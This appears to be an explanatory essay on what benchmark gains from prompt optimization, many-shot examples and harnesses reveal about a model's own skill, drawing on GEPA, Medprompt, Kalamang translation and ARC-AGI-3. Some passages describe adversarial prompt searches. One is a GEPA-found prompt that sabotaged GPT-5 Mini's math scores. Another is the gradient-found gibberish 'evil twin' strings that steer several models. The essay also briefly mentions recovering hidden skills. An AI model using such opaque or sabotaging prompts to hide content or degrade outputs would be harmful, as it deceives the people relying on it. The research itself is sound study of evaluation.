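A gain that carries over to new problems may come from how the model presents its answers, not from better skill or method. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tuned prompts for a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. GEPA raised the share of exactly correct answers on 250 held-out problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, or 14 more problems, while SkillOpt's gain during the search shrank to 0.4 points on the same test. The main change in the GEPA prompt was an instruction, containing no mathematics, to output only the final answer in a box, without the explanation the model usually added. The model had presumably solved most of those 14 problems with the original prompt too, but lost credit for how it presented the answers. By METR's rule, such failures are spurious, and the higher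 score is the fairer measure of the model.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini worse at mathematics without contradicting the task. The search used AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and produced a prompt that mixed the usual instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins. On the 2025 problems, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most cases the model had ended its reply with the literal placeholder for the answer instead of a number. The effect carried over to new problems, but it was an effect on formatting and doesn't show that the prompt removed the model's ability to do mathematics.

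### Other tasks

A prompt that works on a different test of the same kind of skill is less likely to depend on quirks of the first test. Yang and colleagues tested the best instructions for GSM8K on two other sets of math problems, MultiArith and AQuA. PaLM 2-L solved 95.3% of MultiArith and 54.3% of AQuA with the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The best scores from four simple baselines, including an empty prompt, were 87.5% and 48.4%. The instruction's advantage was therefore about 8 points on MultiArith and 6 on AQuA, compared with 8.4 on GSM8K.

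In IFBench, one of the six benchmarks in the GEPA experiments, the test problems differ more from the training problems. IFBench tests whether a model obeys exact requirements for its output, such as mentioning a word at least three times, and the 58 kinds of requirement in the test do not occur in the training data. GEPA raised the IFBench score by 4.93 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and by 1.71 with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. A variant of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.90% to 28.23%. Lessons about one set of requirements helped little with another, and could lower the score.

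### Other models

Agrawal and colleagues also tuned prompts entirely with Qwen3 8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini. The table compares the results with those of prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. All scores are for GPT-4.1 Mini on held-out problems. The last column divides the gain from the Qwen prompts by the gain from the prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini | Tuned on Qwen3 8B | Share of gain |
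|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several articles) | 38.00 | 69.00 | 65.67 | 89% |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 46.33 | 51.67 | 54.67 | 156% |
| PUPA (hiding private details in requests) | 78.57 | 94.47 | 90.05 | 72% |
| IFBench (exact output requirements) | 47.79 | 52.72 | 49.83 | 41% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.33 | 59.33 | 52.67 | 33% |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 58.20 | 64.13 | 59.31 | 19% |
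| Average | 53.03 | 65.22 | 62.03 | 74% |

On average, about three quarters of the gain remained. Nearly all of it remained on HotpotQA, where the prompt explains the task in plain words that any capable model can follow, but most of it was lost on the two mathematics tests. The small differences are uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems with five attempts each, and the Qwen prompt's gain there is only five more correct answers out of 150.

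In *Beyond the Answer*, prompts evolved with one model often failed to transfer to others. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 100% on algebra and 94.44% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with prompts it had evolved for those tests. But on GLM 5, a handwritten prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning did better in algebra, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a handwritten prompt did better on both tests. The paper suggests that the evolved prompts capture patterns specific to DeepSeek. The evidence is thin because the published percentages are consistent with tests of only 36 questions each, so one question changes a score by 2.8 points.

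It is tempting to read a failure to transfer as a sign that the prompt was a trick of some kind. But an answer key works with any model that can read it, and a password works only with the model that somebody trained to respond to it, although in that case the whole skill is in the weights. The two kinds of transfer give nearly opposite results for these prompts:

| Prompt | New problems, same model | Same problems, another model |
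|---|---|---|
| List of answers in plain text | Fails | Works |
| Password for a hidden skill | Works | Fails |
| Full method in plain words | Works | Works if the model can follow it |
| General advice | Works if the model has the skill | Works if that model has the skill too |

When a prompt works on new problems but not with another model, the second model may lack the skill, it may already do as well without the prompt, or the prompt may depend on a peculiarity of the first model's training. All three are compatible with the first model having had the skill all along. Success with many models is harder to interpret, because the prompt may teach a method that all of them can follow, or they may share a skill because they learned from similar data. If every model has the skill, a prompt that gives a full method and one that gives general advice would both work with all of them, so the evaluator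 still has to read the prompt and vary its contents to tell them apart.

### Unreadable strings that work like readable prompts

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prompts have evil twins* that many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible counterpart with much the same effect. They gave a readable prompt to Vicuna-7B, collected 100 of its outputs, and had GPT-4 guess the prompt. They then used greedy coordinate gradient, starting from this guess, to search for the string of tokens that made the 100 outputs most probable.

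They measured the result by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

ln P(output | original prompt) − ln P(output | twin)

over outputs drawn with the original prompt. It is zero if the two prompts give every output the same probability. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4's readable guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had 19.4. Over 100 prompts, the twin came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 92% of comparisons.

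Next, they gave the 100 twins to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B, and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompt. The top rating went to 71 of the 100 replies from Vicuna-7B, 75 from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, the only model below 50. The search used only Vicuna's weights, but the strings it found also worked on models with very different training, so their effect can't be specific to Vicuna.

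The example still contains "aerate soil" and a fragment of "ways", which is part of the explanation. But the gibberish matters too. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, the outputs generally changed more for the twins than for the readable prompts. Among the Pythia models, which differ only in size, twins found on large models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer from small models to larger ones was weaker. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reviews further evidence that such strings transfer to some degree, including from one model to much larger ones.

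A twin encodes the same request as its original, though it might look like noise to a reader. A search could in principle hide a method or some answers in the same way. Testing on held-out problems still works for such prompts, because it doesn't require understanding them.

### How far the score can drop

Statistical theory can limit the drop on new problems without a held-out test. Before seeing any problems, somebody assigns each possible prompt p a prior probability π(p), with all the probabilities adding up to at most one. Let the error be the share of problems the model gets wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of n training problems,

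true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/π(p)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The proof is short:

1. For one prompt fixed in advance, the chance that its error on n random problems is lower than its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). This is a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality.
2. Give each prompt its own share of the total risk, π(p) × δ.
3. Set e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solve for t, which gives the square root above.
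4. The shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no prompt exceeds its limit, including whichever prompt the search returns.

The formula doesn't include the number of prompts the search tried, because the limit holds for all of them at once. The limit depends instead on ln(1/π(p)), the prompt's information content in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

If every 50-token string from a vocabulary of 50,000 has the same prior probability, each prompt has a negative log probability of 50 × ln 50,000, or about 541 nats. With n = 1,000 problems and δ = 0.05, the limit is then √((541 + 3)/2,000), or about 0.52, so a prompt with no training errors could still fail on about half of new problems. A fluent prompt to which a language model gives a probability of e^(−100) has a negative log probability of 100 nats, and the limit falls to about 0.23. For a prompt fixed before anyone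 saw the problems, that term is zero and the limit is about 0.04, which is why a test on 1,000 held-out problems is much more informative than the theorem.

The formula rests on the same idea as the counting arguments about prompt length. A prompt needs about 693 nats to store 1,000 random yes-or-no answers, and with that many nats the theorem's limit is 0.59. The limit is useful only for prompts with too few nats to store the answers.

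*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies a close relative of this formula, a PAC-Bayes bound, to prompts for CLIP, a model that compares images with texts. CLIP classifies images using one prompt per class, such as "This is a dog", and assigns each image to the class whose prompt fits best. The prior is LLaMA-7B, a language model that never sees the images. The bound increases with the sum of −ln(probability) over all the tokens in the set of prompts, so it is lower for common phrases than for gibberish of the same length. This version has a slightly larger numerator, and in the example with 100 nats it gives 0.24 instead of 0.23.

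Some prompts were handwritten, and others came from a greedy search that tried every token in CLIP's vocabulary to reduce the training error. The table shows percentages for one version of CLIP. The last two columns are upper limits on the true error, the first using the same prior probability for every prompt and the second using LLaMA-7B as the prior.

| Images and prompts | Training error | Test error | Limit, equal prior | Limit, LLaMA-7B prior |
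|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, search | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, search | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| OfficeHome, search | 7.0 | 11.5 | 60.1 | 26.0 |
| ImageNet, handwritten | 24.3 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |

On ImageNet, the limit on test error was about 6 points above the actual test error, very tight for this field. Earlier limits for neural networks on ImageNet that also used no data to choose the prior were above 90%. The result is weaker with few examples. With 20 training images per class on CIFAR-10, the search reached a training error of 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%, but the limit was 63.4%.

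They also ran the search with random labels on some of the CIFAR-10 training images. As the share of random labels grew, training accuracy fell along with test accuracy. Prompts of five tokens per class couldn't memorize the wrong labels, so in this setting a prompt could do little to supply the answers itself.

The theorem has conditions that are easy to violate. The training problems have to be a random sample of the problems the prompt will later run on, so the theorem doesn't cover a move to another task. The prior and the model must not depend on the training problems. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may have been trained on some of their images, because its training data is not public. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) deals with small samples by using separate data to choose a better prior.

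Akinwande and colleagues also note that their analysis can't explain why good prompts exist for CLIP, which depends on what CLIP learned in training. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't distinguish a prompt that teaches a model something new from one that brings out what it already learned. The rule for weaving is one or two sentences long and might take 100 nats to encode, about as many as two sentences of general advice.

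The number of nats needed to reach a prompt limits how much it can teach, though. "Let's do the math!" is a common phrase and might take 20 nats to reach. It raised PaLM 2-L from 34.0% to 76.3% on the word problems, and four words can't contain a method for solving them, so the model must already have had the skill. A GEPA prompt of several hundred words can contain both a method and a good deal of factual knowledge, and we can't tell from its held-out score alone how much of the gain came from either.

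## Is a prompt with a thousand worked examples a form of training?

A prompt with a thousand worked examples can do much of what training does. With enough examples, a model can apply a bank's own way of sorting customer messages, or translate a language it had never encountered, without any change to its weights. But part of the gain comes from the examples showing the model which familiar task to do, rather than teaching it something new. Controls with random, meaningless or reversed labels help to separate these two effects. When judging what a model can do, who supplied the information matters more than whether it arrived through the prompt or the weights.

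### From ten examples to a thousand

In-context learning is when a model improves at a task by using examples in the prompt, with its weights unchanged. Early models had room for only a few examples. The original Llama-2 has a context window of about 4,000 tokens. By 2025, windows of 100,000 to a million tokens were available, enough for a whole training set. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025) reports that Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) that scores can keep improving up to thousands of examples.

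Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured how adding examples to the prompt affects accuracy on five datasets of short texts that a model has to sort into categories. In one dataset, customers write to a bank and the model chooses among 77 topics, such as a failed top-up or a stolen card. A thousand of these examples take about 27,000 tokens. Going from 10 random examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by up to 50.8 points, and by 36.8 on average for a version of Llama-2 with a window of 80,000 tokens. The models could output only valid category names, so the gain didn't come from avoiding invalid answers. Ten examples can show at most ten of the 77 topics, and much of the gain probably came from information that the short prompt lacked.

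Larger models had less to gain. On a collection with 151 categories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved but levelled off early, although the prompts went up to 3,000 examples. The models could write any answer, and part of their improvement came from giving fewer invalid category names.

Bertsch and colleagues suspect that a model answers mostly by looking up similar examples, not by working out a general rule while reading. To test this, they restricted the network so that each example could draw only on nearby examples, while the question could still draw on all of them. Accuracy stayed nearly the same. If they are right, a long prompt works rather like the table of answers that Hsu and Lai gave their random network. But when Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples by category, accuracy on the 151 categories fell by 25.7 points, so an example's neighbours do seem to matter.

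### Random labels and meaningless labels

A model may not need the answers in worked examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models 16 examples for each of 26 classification and multiple-choice tasks, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores usually fell by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, the models kept 92% to 100% of the gain from adding examples in three of the four cases examined closely. In the fourth, the score fell by nearly ten points.

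Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the comparisons. Replacing the label names with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text. The examples had mainly shown the models what kind of text to expect and which labels were available, much as Reynolds and McDonell had argued for translation. Random labels contain no answers, so the gain that remains with them can't come from answers in the prompt.

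Another control is to let the model write the answers. In *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, the model uses a few correctly labelled examples to label other texts, and a selection of these is added to the prompt. If the longer prompt raises the score, the improvement can't come from answers that somebody else supplied, because the model wrote all the added ones.

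Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, in which the examples tell the model which known task to perform, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new link between texts and labels. They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 sorting tasks:

- Correct labels, such as "positive" for a film review that praises the film. Both abilities can help here.
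- Random labels, which leave only task recognition.
- Meaningless labels, such as 0 for every negative review and 1 for every positive one, with no description of the task. Since the link is new, the model has to learn it from the examples.

With random labels, even the smallest version of GPT-3 scored about ten points above guessing after eight examples, but larger models and more examples improved scores little. With meaningless labels, small models did badly regardless of the number of examples, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a model with 66 billion weights scored as well with meaningless labels as with correct ones. These results qualify the finding of Min and colleagues, who mostly tested models of up to 13 billion weights, because correct labels help larger models considerably more than random ones do.

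A model that succeeds with meaningless labels may still have learned little from the prompt. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it might translate the new labels back into concepts it already has, which would be an advanced form of task recognition. For film reviews, the model may only need to learn whether 1 means positive or negative, which is a single bit. Its ability to judge reviews would then come entirely from the weights.

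Task recognition and task learning may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) that the two compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

Reversed labels are a harder test, because the model has to act against what it knows. The evidence conflicts. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the correct reply was "No" wherever it would normally be "Yes", and vice versa. Models with only examples in the prompt struggled severely, and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) worked much better. With fewer than ten examples, though, the fine-tuned models were nearly guessing, which can look like an advantage when the habitual answer is always wrong. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*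 (2025), every model tested learned reversed labels, such as "non-hate" for hateful texts, from examples in the prompt alone on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. The tasks and models differed, so neither result settles the question.

### A language from a grammar book

The clearest cases of teaching use information that the model can't already have. Kalamang, for example, is a newly documented language with almost no text online. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues put a Kalamang grammar book into the prompt and reported that models could then translate to and from the language. The book contains both grammatical explanations and example sentences with English translations, and the original study did not separate their effects.

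Aycock, Stap and colleagues did so with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024). The table shows the results on 100 test sentences. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the letters and words of a translation match those of a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
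| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only its translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Translated sentences with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Only its explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A few sentences chosen for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The book roughly tripled the scores, and the model can't have known beforehand that "bal" means dog or "sor" means fish, so the prompt must have supplied the vocabulary. But the translated examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement, although they make up less than a fifth of the book. Translation into Kalamang scored only 0.7 points higher with the whole book than with the sentences that had word-by-word notes. Translation into English scored 0.3 points lower with the whole book than with the plain examples.

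Aycock and colleagues also found that they could predict the scores from the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt. This probably explains why the explanations alone helped, since they also contain Kalamang words. It also explains why 800 well-chosen tokens did better than the whole book when the model translated into Kalamang. The model seems to have used the book mostly as a dictionary.

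Grammar did help the model pick the original Kalamang sentence over a version with its words rearranged, a task that depends on grammar. Adding a long list of grammatical features, such as word-order rules, to the example sentences raised accuracy by up to 3 points.

These results show that a successful long prompt may teach something much simpler than its contents suggest. They don't show that models can't learn a method from a text, because they concern one modest model from 2024, short sentences and an automatic score, and none of the researchers speaks Kalamang.

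### The same examples in the weights

If a long prompt is a form of training, the same material should have similar effects in the prompt and in the weights. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took about an hour on one GPU, and compared it with Gemini given the same sentences in its prompt. The fine-tuned model scored higher translating into Kalamang (34.2 to 26.6), and Gemini scored higher translating into English (33.1 to 28.6).

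Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that a model can use new facts much more flexibly when they are in its prompt than when it is fine-tuned on them. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash sentences about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. They then gave the model the description and asked it to choose the name from four options. With all the sentences in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After plain fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had followed a description in training.

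The gap was smaller in other tests. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a web of related facts about 110 invented categories. When the training material contained only one fact about a category, the model struggled to infer the rest with either method. Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added these inferences to the training material. In many tests, fine-tuning then worked better than putting the facts in the prompt.

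*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite with invented languages. Each language consists of strings built by fixed rules, such as that a certain part is either "31" or "123". The test measures whether a model gives valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. A score of 1 means it always does, and guessing scores 0.5. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model families averaged from 0.59 (Llama-3) to 0.78 (Qwen and Mistral). After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, all 18 models scored above 0.99. Most models also did better with fine-tuning when the number of examples was the same. When the rules were altered, the two methods did equally well only on the language closest to the original.

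The two studies test different abilities. Lampinen and colleagues test whether a model can use a stated fact in a new way, which is easier when the fact is in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues test whether a model can learn a precise pattern from many strings, which is better suited to repeated adjustment of the weights. The models in the Ghosh study also had at most 13 billion weights and no training in following instructions. In-context learning did worst when the languages used tokens that the models had rarely seen in training, which suggests that learning from a prompt depends more on earlier training than adjusting the weights does.

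### Examples as a temporary change of weights

Several theorists have suggested that examples in a prompt act like a brief round of training. *Learning without training* (2025) describes the effect of each token in the prompt as an implicit change of weights that lasts only as long as the token is there. In each block of a transformer, the attention layer passes a vector to a layer that multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Let a be this vector when the model receives only the question, and let a + Δa be the vector when examples come first. Then

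W(a + Δa) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The left side is what the layer computes with the examples. The right side is what it would compute without them if its weights had changed by ΔW. Suppose the weight and the input are single numbers, the weight is 3, and the examples change the input from 2 to 4. The output is then 3 × 4 = 12. Without the examples, a weight of 6 would give the same output, since 6 × 2 = 12.

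This is an exact identity, so it holds for any text in front of the question, including gibberish, and doesn't show that the model has learned anything. The weight change also depends on the question. If another question has an input of 3, which the examples also move to 4, the equivalent weight is 4 instead of 6. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to later blocks and to every position in the text, with a separate ΔW for each position. Ordinary training produces one set of weights for all questions, so the analogy is looser than it first appears.

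### Prompts that last

Developers can train a small set of vectors to replace a long text in the prompt. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cartridges* while keeping the model frozen. The vectors work much like a soft prompt that acts at every layer. When they were trained only to predict the text, the model could recite it perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions. The researchers then had the model write questions and answers about the text and trained the vectors to reproduce the answers. On long documents, these vectors performed as well as the full prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. On a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook, they scored 11 points higher than a prompt with the first 130,000 tokens.

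Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, moved the contents of a prompt into the weights themselves:

1. Split the text into separate rules or facts.
2. Have a model write practice questions, and record which rules apply to each.
3. Let the model answer each question with only those rules in its prompt.
4. Train it to give the same answers without the rules.

On a task with 30 shop discount rules, the trained model calculated about 36% of the prices correctly without seeing the rules, more than it did with all of them in its prompt. On Kalamang, training raised the score from 15.88 to 24.48, still below the score with the material in the prompt. Training could not put the discount rules into the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, which was unable to use them from the prompt. It got only 4.53% of prices right with the rules in its prompt and 3.44% after training.

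Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, often keep written notes instead. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that work for weeks or months, store the results of their actions and turn records of past work into reusable procedures. The harness loads these notes into later prompts. Researchers have begun to test this directly. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges professional assignments in five-level ladders, so that an agent can reuse on later tasks what it learned on earlier ones.

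An agent that uses all its notes for every task can do slightly worse than one that never updates its notes. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had an agent repair code over 12 rounds and save instructions that had passed execution tests. Over 27 randomly ordered sequences of tasks, an agent that retrieved only the notes for the current family of tasks scored 0.055 higher than one that never updated its notes, and 0.063 higher than one that used all its notes for every task.

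### What remains of the difference

Training used to differ from prompting because its effects lasted, while an ordinary prompt disappears when the conversation ends. But a memory file persists as long as the harness keeps loading it, so someone who tests an agent with an empty file may underestimate what the agent will do after a month of work. The harness supplies the notes in that file, though, so someone who copies only the weights doesn't get them.

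A prompt can still hold only what fits in the window, and Bertsch and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on far more examples than would fit gave the best results on most of their datasets. The comparison with training matters to an evaluator mainly because success with 27,000 tokens of examples is much weaker evidence about the weights than success with a ten-word instruction.

The cost of training or prompting a model doesn't affect whether it has a skill, though it matters to users. The owner pays for training once but pays for a long prompt with every question. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when the cost of each answer matters most.

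Who supplied the information matters most. A thousand expert solutions, whether in the prompt or in a training set, can teach a model something that a user without the expert could not get from it. If an agent wrote its own notes after experimenting and running tests, anyone with the same model and tests could probably obtain similar notes, so it makes sense to count them as part of what the model can do in that setting.

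An evaluator can estimate the expert's contribution by running the long prompt three times: with the expert's answers, with the model's own answers to the same problems, and with random answers. If the score rises equally in all three runs, the expert's answers added nothing. If it rises only with the expert's answers, the model needed information it could not produce itself. In that case, the evaluator should not credit the model with the skill unless its intended users would have that information.

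## What do large benchmark gains from prompt engineering show?

A large gain shows that the model could do more than its score on the bare questions suggested. Whether the extra skill is the model's own depends on what the researchers added. In the best-known cases, they mostly gave the model more computation or a better memory, neither of which contains answers. But some harnesses also include strategies, or even whole solutions, that people worked out in advance.

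| Added to the bare question | What the model gets | Information from outside |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction | A way of working, such as writing out steps | Almost none |
| Worked examples | The format, and perhaps facts or a method | Some, if other people wrote the answers |
| Several attempts with a vote | More tries and fewer slips | None, because a vote needs no answer key |
| Tools, such as running code | Exact calculation and fast search | The tool's results, though the model decides how to use it |
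| Memory handling | Its own earlier observations and reasoning | None that it hadn't already received |
| Knowledge of the test | Strategies or solutions for these problems | Often a lot |

### From "step by step" to Medprompt

In 2022, researchers found that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. The instruction "Let's think step by step" was often enough to make them do this. In the OPRO experiments, it more than doubled PaLM 2-L's score on school word problems. The instruction helps mainly by giving the model more computation, because the network runs once for every token it writes and can use its earlier steps.

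Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, combined step-by-step reasoning with worked examples and voting. They called the recipe Medprompt and tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4, mainly on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers every question in a separate training set and explains its reasoning. A program discards the questions it gets wrong.
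2. For each test question, the program finds the five remaining training questions that are closest in meaning and puts them in the prompt, together with GPT-4's explanations.
3. GPT-4 reasons step by step and answers. It does this five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins.

GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained further on medical questions, had scored 86.5%. When Nori and colleagues added Medprompt's methods one at a time, step-by-step reasoning contributed 3.4 points, and the examples and the vote contributed 2.2 points each. They note that a different order would have given somewhat different figures.

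Of the three parts, only the examples could have added medical knowledge, since a similar question might contain the fact that the test question requires. But the program kept only questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly by itself, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations, so the answer key did little more than confirm GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 didn't seem to lack expert knowledge either. In a comparison with fixed examples and no vote, it scored 83.8% with explanations by medical experts and 86.9% with its own.

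Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset until they had finalized Medprompt. It scored 91.3% on these questions and 90.6% on the rest, so it was not overfitted to the questions they had worked with. On eight further tests, covering subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, it beat a plain prompt by 7.3 points on average, close to its 7.1-point gain on the medical tests. Some of the questions may still have been in GPT-4's training data. An earlier test by some of the same researchers found no sign of this but couldn't rule it out. If they were, part of the gain could come from the prompt making memorized answers easier to retrieve.

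### When the next model no longer needs the prompt

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave it the same medical tests. With a plain prompt and no examples, it scored 96.0% on MedQA, well above GPT-4 with Medprompt. It also did better on a Japanese licensing exam from February 2024, which took place after its training data ended (98.2% against 92.7%). They then tried several kinds of prompting on o1-preview:

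- Five worked examples lowered its MedQA score, and examples hurt on average across all the tests.
- A more detailed description of the task helped slightly.
- A vote over several runs helped on every test.
- Telling the model to take its time made it reason for longer and tended to raise its accuracy.

More computation still helped, but examples and descriptions helped much less than before. This may be partly a ceiling effect, because a small share of MedQA's questions have wrong or ambiguous answers.

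The same thing has happened on a larger scale with step-by-step reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar games, this reasoning began as a harness, an outside program wrapped around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed its own version internally and later sold it as o1. The paper predicts that the best general ideas in today's harnesses will also end up inside models.

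The history is consistent with the older models already having the skill and training only making it the default, since a habit that one sentence can trigger should be easy to train. But o1-preview is a different model, and its training may have added skill as well as habit. Training can also add information that the prompt used to supply. If a developer trained its next model on the Kalamang grammar book, the gain from putting the book in the prompt would shrink or disappear, even though the earlier model knew no Kalamang.

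The contents of the prompt are better evidence than the behavior of later models, because "Let's think step by step" can't teach medicine or arithmetic. Fine-tuning the older model would also provide evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden skill by training on a single demonstration. If GPT-4 needed similarly little training to reason in steps without being prompted to, it almost certainly had the skill already.

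### Twenty-nine attempts at a puzzle

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%.

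Land's program collects up to 29 solutions per puzzle, stopping early if the first ones agree. Some come from models that read the grids as text, others from models that look at them as images or write code. Three language models then judge all the solutions and their reasoning. Each gives two points to the solution it finds most convincing and one point to its second choice, and the two grids with the most points become the guesses.

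The judges matter because the right answer to a hard puzzle is often in the minority. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more cases than a majority vote would have. Someone who knew the answer could supply almost five bits by picking one of 29 solutions, but the judges had no answer key, so the models supplied those bits. Land also found that prompts prescribing how to solve a puzzle made results worse, because the solutions became too similar. This suggests the gain did not come from his own ideas about the puzzles.

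The 72.9% score came from a system that combines several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so it still doesn't measure the skill of any one model. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle.

### Harnesses built for particular games

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. For each level a model completes, the number of actions in the human baseline is divided by the number the model took, and the result is squared to give the score, which is capped slightly above the human level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and a model that needs 100 gets 1%. A harness that halves the number of actions can therefore quadruple the score for a level.

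At release, the best models scored 0.5% or less. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all the public games. The results varied widely between games. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that let it run Python code to search its record of the game. On the game BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

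*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness did sometimes carry over. The example also shows that Opus 4.6 could play at least one game almost perfectly, though its official score suggested that it could play none.

The paper distinguishes two ways a harness can contain too much information about the benchmark. First, its builder may know which games will be tested. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, which is the software equivalent of a giveaway prompt. Second, the harness may contain strategies for this type of game that raise the score but don't help with anything else. ARC Prize therefore decided to use no specially designed harness for its official scores.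 Every model received the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

OpenAI objected in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to lost memory. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of cutting it (compaction), as it does in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one provider so that comparisons are fair.

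### Astra's two scores

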